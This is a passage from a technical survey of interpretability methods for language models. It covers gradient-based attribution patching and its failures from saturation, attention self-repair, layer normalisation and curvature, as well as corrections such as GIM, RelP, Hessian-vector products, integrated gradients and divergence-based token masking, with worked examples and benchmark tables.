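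4. Repeat for each of the L layers, then add up the absolute values of each component's L estimates and divide by L − 1. The divisor is L − 1 because dropping a component's own layer always gives it zero.

Suppose the component with an estimate of 0.1 is in a 36-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 10. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other 34 gives 0.1. The result is (10 + 3.4)/35 = 0.38, which is still below the true effect of 1 but nearly four times the original estimate. That may be enough to put the component among those a researcher then checks exactly.

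GradDrop needs L backward passes, or about half that with reused intermediate results. It greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because a component whose effects cancel on one prompt often has effects that don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for single prompt pairs, the softmax repair alone for attention components across many prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons across many prompts.

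### Two positions that carry the same value

Recomputing the softmax exactly does not help when two positions supply the same information. The attention weights must sum to one, so when one position's score falls, its attention moves to the other positions, mostly to those with the highest remaining scores. If those positions have value vectors similar to its own, the head's output hardly changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

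The softmax derivative shows the effect on gradients. Write uₖ for ∂F/∂aₖ, the rate at which the output rises with the weight on position k. Then

∂F/∂sⱼ = aⱼ · Σ over k ≠ j of aₖ(uⱼ − uₖ)

Raising sⱼ takes attention from the other positions, so it helps only to the extent that position j contributes more than they do. If every position with a substantial weight contributes equally, the differences vanish and the gradient is nearly zero, even though the uₖ themselves may be large. (The same formula covers saturation: when aⱼ is close to 1, all the other aₖ are close to 0.)

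Consider a head with three positions, scores of 10, 10 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0.

| Scores lowered by 20 | Weights | Head output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 1.000 |
| First only | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 1.000 |
| First and second | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.000 |

The gradient with respect to each of the first two scores is about 0.00001. These gradients predict that lowering both scores by 20 will reduce the output by 0.0005, but the actual reduction is almost exactly 1. The two-sentence prompt has the same kind of redundancy, but here it occurs inside a single head.

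Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair among the most important 1% of attention weights in several models. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal uₖ. On average, they found between 65 and 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, lowering the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of lowering each alone.

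Whether the small gradient is an error depends on which intervention it is used to predict. Lowering one score changes nothing, so the gradient is accurate for that intervention and wrong only for changing the interacting scores together. AtP* judges methods against the exact effect of patching one component at a time, and a method that estimates joint effects could do worse than the plain gradient by that standard. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this, saying they "naively assumed" that a change early in the model always affects all the interacting scores together.

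### Three changes to the backward pass

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three places.

The change aimed at self-repair divides the scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the softmax, which flattens the weights and gives more influence to positions whose values differ. In the example, halving the scores raises the third position's weight from 0.00002 to 0.003, and the gradient grows about 150-fold. The gradient then predicts a reduction of 0.07 for lowering both scores, which is much better than 0.0005 but still far from 1. Edin and colleagues chose the value 2 from results for one model on two datasets rather than deriving it.

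GIM also treats the size of the vector as a constant in layer normalisation, which the next part of this section examines.

Finally, it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues illustrate why with a query of 4X and a key of 5X. At X = 3, the query is 12, the key is 15, and their product, the score, is 180. Setting X to zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient times the change in X gives 120 × 3 = 360, because the product rule counts X once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct value of 180.

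Halving the gradient works only because the replacement is zero. If a patch changes X from 3 to 2, the score falls from 180 to 80, a change of 100. The ordinary gradient predicts 120 and the halved one predicts 60. In this example, halving helps when the replacement is below 1.5 and hurts above it. Edin and colleagues also point out that a component may feed mainly the query or mainly the key, in which case dividing by two is too coarse.

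The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is a shared set of tasks for finding the connections inside a model that produce a behaviour. One of its measures keeps only the top-ranked connections, gives the others their values from an altered prompt, and records how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, averaged over circuits of different sizes. On this measure, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients, 0.93 for plain gradients and 0.27 for a random ranking.

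A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1. A score above 2 means that the selected connections push the output towards the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because the selection leaves out connections that push the output away from it. On the benchmark's other measure, the distance from the full model's behaviour, GIM and integrated gradients tied at 0.07 and plain gradients scored 0.08. Edin and colleagues object that this measure ignores the signs of the scores and penalises a method for correctly finding connections with negative effects. Together, the results suggest that GIM is mainly better at distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones.

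The benchmark also offers some support for their view of joint effects. Exact patching of single connections scored slightly higher than GIM on one task with GPT-2 (2.30 against 2.24). But with Qwen-2.5 0.5B it scored lower on both tasks tested (1.21 against 2.02 and 0.85 against 2.47), so measuring each connection's separate effect exactly didn't produce the best circuits there.

For token attribution, Edin and colleagues removed each of GIM's changes in turn. The table shows the results on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. The measure is the average relative fall in the model's output as spaces replace more and more of the top-scoring tokens, so higher is better.

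| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| GIM | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GIM without softmax temperature | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| GIM without frozen normalisation | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| GIM without halving | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

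The change that addresses self-repair contributes least. Across the six datasets, removing it usually lowered the score only slightly and sometimes raised it, although on hate-speech detection with Qwen-2.5 3B the score fell from 0.63 to 0.50. Most of the gain comes from using halving and frozen normalisation together, both of which earlier researchers had proposed. Adding either one alone to the plain gradient produced smaller and less consistent gains. The experiments therefore don't show that self-repair is the main reason plain gradients fail, although it is common and the proof that it suppresses gradients is sound.

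### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation divides the residual vector x by a measure of its size (the original version subtracts the mean first). In its simplest form it computes x/‖x‖. Multiplying x by a positive number doesn't change this output, so the gradient at x has no component along x, and gradient × input for the whole vector is zero.

The residual stream at the last position passes through a final normalisation. As a result, the gradient × input scores of the components that wrote to the stream there sum to almost exactly zero, however confident the prediction is. The small deviation from zero comes from a tiny constant that models add to prevent division by zero.

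Some methods avoid this by freezing the normalisation, that is, treating ‖x‖ as a constant in the backward pass. A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose one component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), so that x = (3, 4) and ‖x‖ = 5. The output is the first coordinate after normalisation, 0.6.

| Component removed | Actual drop in output | Ordinary gradient | Frozen normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
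| (3, 0) | 0.6 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| (0, 4) | −0.4 | −0.384 | 0 |

Freezing gives the exact answer for the component that writes in the output's direction. It misses the other component's entire effect, which is to shrink everything else by making x longer. The ordinary gradient captures this rescaling almost perfectly. The frozen scores add up to the full output of 0.6, while the ordinary ones add up to zero.

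Kramár and colleagues analysed whether to freeze the normalisation scale when estimating the effect of a patch, using a toy model that only normalises. If the replacement vector has the same length as the original, freezing is exact at any angle between them, while the ordinary estimate's error at a right angle is as long as the normalised vector. With rare exceptions, freezing is also better whenever the angle exceeds 60 degrees, but it usually does worse when the replacement is close to the original. On this analysis, freezing suits patches of the whole residual stream, which tend to change its direction much more than its length, but not patches of single heads or neurons, which change the stream very little.

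### Relevance propagation

Frozen normalisation and halving belong to an older approach, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP distributes the prediction's logit backwards through the network so that the shares in every layer add up to that logit (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution to the sum, which is the same as gradient × input. Other operations need special rules. Early versions for transformers had rules for attention blocks but did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks.

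Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list the current rules, most of which amount to holding part of an operation constant during an ordinary backward pass:

| Operation | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Treats the denominator as constant |
| Activation function x · Φ(x) | Treats Φ(x) as constant |
| Attention | Treats the attention weights as constant |
| Product of two inputs (gating) | Halves the gradient |

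The activation rule corrects for another form of saturation. GELU, a common activation function, multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At x = −0.75, its output is −0.17 but its slope is only 0.001, so the gradient predicts almost no change if the input is set to zero. The rule holds Φ(x) at 0.227, which gives −0.75 × 0.227 = −0.17, exactly the difference between the output at x and the output at zero.

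RelP uses these rules in attribution patching. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the LRP coefficient instead of the gradient, and still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere, one gives the other an object, and the model must name the recipient. They measured how closely each method's estimates correlated with the results of exact activation patching. Each cell gives the correlation for ordinary attribution patching first and RelP second.

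| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models. GPT-2 has no gating, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use the attention rule in any model, so the jump in correlation from 0.01 to 0.96 for GPT-2 Large comes from two small changes, to normalisation and the activation function. The jump also fits the toy analysis of freezing, since the researchers patched whole layers rather than single neurons. RelP's correlations were lowest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, at 0.55 to 0.62. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that are all ten times too small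 could still have a correlation of 1.

In a separate test on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, with much less computation.

One defect of LRP, which gradients don't share, is that its scores can depend on the order in which a model performs the same calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the product of 2, 3 and 4, using the halving rule. The output of 24 splits into scores of 6, 6 and 12 when computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 when computed as 2 × (3 × 4). Setting any one of the numbers to zero removes the full 24, which is also the gradient × input score for each. LRP's scores can't all match the effects of these single removals because they must sum to 24.

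An experiment confirmed that scores from AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with special rules for attention, depend on the order in which a model multiplies its attention matrices. Two small image classifiers had the same weights and outputs but used different orders, and their AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79.

You et al. also tested whether LRP should pass relevance through the softmax. They masked one token at a time in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and correlated the change in its output with LRP scores. On short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP, which passes relevance through the softmax, and 0.52 for a version that holds the attention weights constant. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.05 on the short sentences and 0.00 on the longer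 reviews.

This result seems to conflict with Edin and colleagues' objection that holding attention weights constant discards crucial information. Under that rule, a word that only directs attention to the right place gets no credit, however necessary it is. The two findings are compatible if the path through the softmax matters but its local gradient measures its importance poorly. BERT differs enough from current decoder-only models that the gap may be a different size in them.

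### Gradients as a first filter

These failures matter less if one uses gradients only to choose which components to patch. A 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, far too many to patch one by one. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the gradient estimate and then patch them exactly, starting with the highest-ranked. Overestimating a component's effect wastes one run, but a component whose effect is underestimated may never be tested, which is why both of their repairs target underestimates.

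They compared attribution patching with several other ways to avoid exhaustive patching:

- patching components in random order
- patching random subsets, then comparing the average effect with and without each component
- patching fixed blocks of components and searching the blocks with the largest effects
- searching a hierarchy of blocks within blocks

The methods were compared by the total number of forward passes they needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. In Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching clearly beat all the alternatives, and AtP* improved on it. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text, so its success does not depend on carefully matched prompts.

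The comparison supports using gradients to rank small components such as heads and neurons. Kramár and colleagues did not include relevance propagation or test whether the sizes of the estimates were accurate. They found that AtP* did notably worse on the name-completion task when they copied original activations into the altered run instead of the reverse, which they could not satisfactorily explain.

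Researchers can estimate how large an effect a ranking might have missed by patching random subsets of the components outside the top of the list. The results give an upper confidence bound on the largest effect among those components. The bound assumes that effects within a subset roughly add up, so strong interactions, like the one between two redundant positions, can make it unreliable too.

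## What second-order corrections repair and what they miss

Attribution patching estimates an effect by extending a straight line from the original activation, but the output usually follows a curve. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) traced this curve for one connection inside a model by gradually moving the connection's value towards its replacement. The output bent away from the line, and the slope at the start overestimated the full effect. Across all connections, the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). An obvious remedy is to also measure how the slope changes.

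### Two backward passes

Let a be an activation, δ the change that a patch makes to it, and M the output measure. The second-order estimate of the patch's effect is

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The first term is the ordinary attribution-patching estimate. The second is the correction, where H is the Hessian of M at a. An activation of 4,096 numbers has a Hessian with nearly 17 million entries, but the correction needs only the Hessian-vector product (HVP) Hδ:

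1. Run the model forward, then backward to get ∇M(a), and keep a record of the operations that produced this gradient.
2. Take the dot product ∇M(a) · δ, which is a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass to differentiate that number with respect to a, treating δ as a constant. The result is Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of δ and Hδ, and halve it.

Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues note in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?* that, in theory, the compute needed for a Hessian-vector product is within an order of magnitude of that needed for a gradient.

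The correction is exact for any quadratic function, such as the product of a query and a key. In the previous section's example of a query 4X and a key 5X, the product is 20X². When X changes from 3 to 2, the correction adds ½ · 40 · 1² = 20 to the gradient's −120, which gives the true change of −100. When X changes from 3 to 0, it adds 180 to −360, which gives the true change of −180. GIM's halving rule is correct only in the second case.

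### A test on five model families

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested the correction on models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. M was the log-probability of the correct next token, and they used three kinds of prompt:

- Name-swap prompts, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The replacement activations come from a prompt with the names swapped.
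- Factual prompts, with a random token in the third position of the altered prompt.
- Greater-than prompts, in which a war starts in a given year and the model must complete a later one. These also use a random third token.

Their main error measure is the average absolute error on the five components with the largest true effects on each task, divided by the range of the true effects. The table gives this error in percent for attention heads. IH stands for Integrated Hessians, a method explained below.

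| Model and prompts | Gradient | One-step HVP | Five-step HVP | IG, 10 points | IH | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, name-swap | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 10.15 | 54.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name-swap | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – | – | 30.56 |
| Pythia-410M, name-swap | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 22.22 | 34.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 44.41 | 77.68 |
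| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – | – | 71.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – | – | 89.50 |

The correction works very well on some tasks, barely helps on others, and on Pythia-410M a single step more than doubles the error.

The second-order correction's results look better when every head counts equally. The median error across all heads fell by 72% in Pythia-410M and by 90% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. But those medians were only 4% to 7% before the correction, so the gradient was already adequate for a typical head. Most of the difficulty lies in the few heads with large effects, which are also the ones researchers care about.

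Head L4H11 in GPT-2 Small detects that a name has already occurred. On name-swap prompts it has the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765, but its gradient estimate is only 0.174, which ranks it 27th. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads by this estimate would discard it. One correction step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, so the head would be kept, although the estimate still misses almost half of its effect.

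Putting a random token in the factual prompts is unnatural, so Zhang and Wang also tried coherent swaps, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. One correction step reduced the mean error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, and that earlier repairs fall short because they account only for the component's own nonlinearity. Their evidence comes from feed-forward neurons, each of which applies an activation function f, with local curvature f″(z), to an input z. The curvature of the final output with respect to z was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z), and the two correlated at only 0.04. Correcting the gradient with ½f″(z)δ², where δ is the change in z, gave errors above 750%.

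This comparison leaves out a factor. If h = f(z) is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = (dM/dh) · f″(z) + (d²M/dh²) · f′(z)²

Even if the rest of the network were linear, the right correction would be ½(dM/dh)f″(z)δ². A local correction that omits dM/dh has the wrong scale and often the wrong sign. A correlation near zero is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show that the activation function contributes little.

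Other results in the study suggest that the activation function contributes most of the gradient's error for neurons. When Zhang and Wang patched neurons before the activation function, the gradient's median error was 35.2% in Pythia-410M and 35.4% in Pythia-2.8B. When they patched after it, the errors were 4.3% and 6.2%. The later layers are the same in both cases, so the activation function must account for most of the difference. The HVP correction reduced the errors by 56% to 67% for patches before the function and by 2% to 7% for patches after it. The correction's main advantage is that it includes both terms of the chain rule, so nobody needs to know in advance which one dominates.

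### Why one Hessian does not cure saturation

In the two-sentence prompt, the second-order correction raises the gradient's estimate of the joint drop from 0.0015 to 0.010, which is still about 300 times smaller than the true drop of 3.05.

The softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), shows why. It is a smooth version of ReLU, nearly flat for negative z and rising with a slope near 1 for positive z. At z = −10, its first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045. Moving z from −10 to 10 raises the function by 10, but the second-order estimate of the rise is only 0.010. Far into the flat region, softplus is almost identical to eᶻ, which equals all of its own derivatives, so the curvature is as tiny as the slope. The log-probability in the two-sentence prompt is the same curve rotated 180° about the origin, since log σ(z) = −log(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

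Higher derivatives at the full prompt wouldn't give the drop either, even if we used infinitely many, because a Taylor series converges only within a certain distance of its starting point. At the full prompt, z is 9 and that distance is about 9.5, but masking both sentences moves z by 12.

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes the same problem in a network that computes exclusive-or, where the output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. The two inputs interact strongly, but the network is saturated at all four input combinations, so its Hessian is zero at each of them. Because ReLU networks have no curvature away from their hinges, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a softplus before taking second derivatives. This replacement doesn't require retraining.

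A long step from a curved region causes the opposite problem. Suppose the target's probability is one half and a patch raises its log-odds by 12. The log-probability actually rises by 0.69. The gradient predicts a rise of 6, and the second-order correction subtracts 18, so the corrected estimate is a fall of 12. Zhang and Wang attribute the failure on Pythia-410M to this kind of overshooting. Adding a third-order term also failed on that model.

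### A warning score

Zhang and Wang also use the correction to detect unreliable estimates. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the gradient estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a) · δ|

A score near zero means that curvature hardly changes the estimate, and a score of 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate. L4H11 scores 1.32. The two-sentence prompt scores 6, so the score detects saturation there, even though the correction can't repair it. A high score is a reason to distrust both the original and corrected estimates.

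In a test on 3,600 estimates for Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%. It flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score identified bad estimates much better once Zhang and Wang excluded the components with the smallest changes or the smallest true effects.

One proposed workflow screens every component with gradients, flags those with high scores, and corrects only the flagged ones. On GPT-2 name-swap prompts, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the benefit of correcting everything with 28% of the computation. But the score, R, contains δᵀHδ, so computing it already gives the one-step correction. Selecting components saves computation only if the flagged ones then receive a more computationally demanding correction, such as one with several steps or an exact patch.

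### Several steps along the path

The multi-step version splits the patch into K equal parts and recomputes the gradient and the HVP at the start of each:

estimate = Σ over k = 1 … K of [∇M(aₖ₋₁) · δ/K + ½ (δ/K)ᵀH(aₖ₋₁)(δ/K)], where aₖ₋₁ = a + (k − 1)δ/K

For the two-sentence prompt, the results are

| Steps K | Estimated drop | Shortfall from 3.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 64% |
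| 5 | 2.98 | 2% |
| 10 | 3.03 | 0.5% |

The function is still flat where the first step starts, but later steps start where it is steep. Each expansion also covers less distance. Five steps move z by 2.4 each, which is within the range where the Taylor series converges, since that range is at least 3.14 from every point on this path. With two steps, each moves z by 6, and the second goes beyond the range in which its series converges.

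Zhang and Wang prove that with K steps the error is at most L‖δ‖³/(6K²), where L bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the path. Doubling the number of steps therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. L is unknown in practice, so they estimated it from three points per path, and the resulting single-step bound held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-410M, five steps reduced the error from 47.48% to 18.03%, and using more than ten improved it little further.

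### Comparison with path integration

Integrated gradients (IG) can follow the same path. If only one head's activation changes along it, that head's exact IG score equals the effect of patching it, because IG satisfies completeness. Zhang and Wang compared five Hessian-vector product (HVP) steps with ten IG points, which by their count both take ten backward passes per head. The two methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and HVP did slightly better on the other two.

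They also report that five HVP steps had a lower error than 35 IG points on Pythia-410M (18.03% versus 18.47%) with less than a third of the compute. But IG with only ten points had an even lower error, 17.26%, so this result is poor evidence that HVP needs less compute than IG.

In theory, well-placed gradients should do better than HVP steps. If IG takes its K gradients at the midpoints of K equal intervals, the same assumption about L gives an error bound of L‖δ‖³/(24K²). That is a quarter of the bound for K HVP steps, with half as many backward passes. On the two-sentence prompt, five midpoint gradients give 3.04 and five HVP steps give 2.98. In an October 2026 follow-up on Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues found that IG with four carefully placed points had the same error as four HVP steps, 1.31%, and took 74 seconds per layer instead of 132.

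Neither method explains the factual results. On Gemma-2-2B they leave almost identical errors, 40.57% and 40.66%, although both should approach the exact effect as the steps get shorter. On Pythia-410M name-swap prompts, IG's error rose slightly when the number of points increased from 10 to 35. Perhaps the output changes too sharply along the path for 35 points to capture, or the estimates and the exact patches didn't measure quite the same intervention. Until someone finds out which, the large factual errors are weak evidence about curvature.

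Integrated Hessians extends IG to pairs of inputs. Janizek and colleagues noticed that an IG score is itself a differentiable function of the input, so one can apply IG to it and ask how much input j contributed to the score of input i. For two different inputs the result is

Γᵢⱼ = δᵢδⱼ · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

with the second derivative taken at x′ + αβδ, where x′ is the baseline and δ is now the difference between the input and the baseline. For i = j there is an extra term containing first derivatives. All the Γᵢⱼ together add up to the change in output.

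In the earlier example, f = (x₁ − x₂)², IG scores both inputs at zero. Integrated Hessians gives each input ½ for its own effect and −½ for its interaction with the other. These scores still sum to zero for each input, but they show that the input has two effects that cancel rather than no effect.

Zhang and Wang found Integrated Hessians less accurate than five-step HVP on all nine tasks, by 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points. They attribute this to the method multiplying δᵀHδ by ¼, when a Taylor correction needs ½. This is true of the double integral alone, but the method also has a first-derivative term that supplies the other quarter. For f = x² between 0 and 1, each term contributes ½, and together they give the correct change of 1. The full method therefore can't undershoot the total in the way they describe, and their explanation applies only if one adds the double integral to the gradient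 at the starting point.

GIM, which is designed to account for joint effects, did worse than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 tasks in this test, which examined heads one at a time.

### Interactions between components

For two components patched together, the second-order correction is

½ δ₁ᵀH₁₁δ₁ + ½ δ₂ᵀH₂₂δ₂ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂

Correcting each component separately omits the last term, the interaction between components, which can be large. On name-swap prompts in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio of each head's combined cross-curvature with the other heads to its own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77 among all 1,152. Methods that ignore cross terms may therefore be inaccurate. One such method is HETA, because Pramanik and colleagues derive its additive approximation by assuming that the cross terms between tokens are negligible.

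Cross terms also complicate Zhang and Wang's claim about scale. They ran five-step HVP on Llama-3.1-8B but judged IG infeasible there, at about 25 GPU-days per task, although both supposedly need ten backward passes per head. They explain this by saying that HVP can handle all heads at once. One computes Hδ with every component's change included in δ, then reads off component i's share as δᵢᵀ(Hδ)ᵢ. But that share includes component i's cross terms with every other component.

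In the two-sentence prompt, masking one sentence lowers the log-probability by 0.048, and five HVP steps for that sentence alone estimate the drop at 0.040. If both sentences move together at every step, each one's share is 1.49, close to its IG score of 1.52, which divides up the joint drop. Moving them together takes less compute because it estimates each sentence's share of the joint drop rather than the effect of masking that sentence alone.

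Flipping the sign of each component's change at random and averaging over many HVPs makes the cross terms cancel on average. However, they still add noise to the estimate, and ratios like those in Qwen3-8B produce a lot of noise.

More accurate scores for single connections can still help find circuits. Zhang and Wang ran the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark on six combinations of model and task, correcting each connection separately. In five of the six, five-step HVP beat plain gradients and IG on both of the benchmark's measures. In the sixth, Gemma-2-2B with name-swap prompts, IG found circuits that recovered much more of the model's performance than HVP's did (3.29 against 2.15).

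### When a correction is worth its cost

Patching a component measures its exact effect in one forward pass. Correcting its estimated effect with a Hessian-vector product (HVP) takes one forward pass and two backward passes, and the result is still approximate. Computing a separate HVP for each component therefore makes little sense if one can run the patch.

Zhang and colleagues' timings on Gemma-2-9B confirm this. They estimated the effects of all 14,336 neurons in a layer on name-swap prompts and measured the total error as a share of the total effect.

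| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.474% | 0.3 |
| Five-step HVP on 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169 |
| Exact patches of the top-ranked neurons | 1.292% | 2.6 |
| Exact patches of all neurons | 0% | 125 |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons with second derivatives took longer than measuring all 14,336 neurons with exact patches. Exact patches are faster partly because a GPU can run many of them in one batch. In another test, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches. Zhang and colleagues then use a few exact patches to correct the remaining estimates, which takes far less computation than using second derivatives.

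The gradient often needs no correction. Zhang and Wang also tested features found by sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into thousands of more interpretable directions. The correction cut the average error by more than 80%, but the gradient estimates already correlated with the exact effects at 0.9996 or higher. The need for correction can differ even between models of the same design. In Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' tests, the gradient was far more accurate on attention outputs in GPT-2 Small than in GPT-2 Large.

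Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found an even larger difference between two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. Both models take camera images and a written instruction, and produce movements with a transformer trained on the same kind of objective. They altered the instructions, for example by using synonyms, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They then patched the attention outputs in the part of each model that generates movements, and measured the change in prediction error. The correlation between gradient estimates of this change and its exact value was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5.

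Reversed directions caused some of the worst errors in π0.5. In four layers, the gradient predicted an effect near zero or slightly positive, but the exact patch had a strongly negative effect. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only from 0.10 to 0.25. Wulff and Cangelosi hypothesize that the models' results differ because of how the instruction reaches the movement generator, but the models also differ in other ways. Wulff and Cangelosi could tell that the gradient had failed in π0.5 only because they had also patched some of its layers exactly.

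## How divergence scores are computed and what they measure

Divergence scores measure the effect of masking a token directly instead of estimating it from a gradient, so saturation and curvature cause no estimation error. The meaning of a score depends on the masking method and on the measure used to compare the model's predictions with and without the mask.

### The procedure

For a prompt of n tokens:

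1. Run the model on the full prompt and store its next-token distribution P.
2. Mask token i and run the model again to get a second distribution Q.
3. Compute D(P‖Q), the KL divergence between them. This is token i's score.
4. Restore token i and repeat with the next token.

Computing divergence scores by masking each of a prompt's n tokens in turn takes n + 1 forward passes and no backward passes. Masking whole sentences reduces the number, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens in 50 sentences needs 51 passes instead of 1,001. Explaining a whole response takes no additional passes, because appending the response to each version of the prompt lets one pass per version give the distribution at every position in the response.

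The first step in computing a divergence score is choosing how to mask the input. Deleting a token shifts the positions of all later ones. Replacing it with a zero or average embedding can add misleading information, so *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a dedicated mask token instead. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which measures how sentences in a model's reasoning affect later ones, leaves the text in place and blocks all attention to one sentence. This method assumes that blocking attention doesn't put the model into states that never occurred in training.

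How tokens are removed can matter a great deal. When Liu and colleagues repeated their token-removal benchmark with padding embeddings instead of zeros, gradient × input lost its clear lead over integrated gradients on the last-word task with Gemma-3 1B, and the two methods scored almost the same (−0.80 and −0.81). Computing a divergence score also involves removing tokens, so the score depends on the removal method too.

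Scoring a response of several tokens also requires combining the scores from different positions. Adding them is well justified for KL because, if the model sampled the response from the full prompt, the sum is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence between the two distributions over entire responses. *Thought Anchors* instead averages the logarithms of the per-token KL values. Two tokens with divergences of 1 and 0.0001 then count the same as two tokens at 0.01, although the first pair's ordinary average is about 0.5. A sentence can therefore score low even if masking completely changed the prediction for one of its words.

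### Direction, and the Jensen–Shannon alternative

KL divergence is not symmetric. D(P‖Q) weights each token by its probability under the full prompt, while D(Q‖P) uses its probability under the masked prompt. Pramanik and colleagues use D(P‖Q), as in the procedure above.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) treats the two distributions alike. It compares each with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

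Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.693, which it reaches only if no token has nonzero probability in both distributions. The table compares the measures on the two-sentence prompt from the first section, assuming that all the probability not on the target goes to one other token.

| Masked | Log-probability drop | D(P‖Q) | D(Q‖P) | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.236 | 0.016 |
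| Both sentences | 3.048 | 3.047 | 8.382 | 0.596 |

For one sentence, D(Q‖P) is five times as large as D(P‖Q). The wrong answer's probability rises from almost zero to about 5%, and only D(Q‖P) gives that rise much weight.

*IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses JSD to measure how strongly the system prompt and the user's messages influence a reply. The paper gives three reasons for preferring it. First, masking has no natural direction, so a symmetric measure suits it. Second, JSD has an upper limit, which makes scores comparable across prompts and models, whereas KL can become infinite if masking removes all probability from a token. Third, according to the paper, JSD is a lower bound on the error rate of the best possible classifier for telling samples from P and Q apart.

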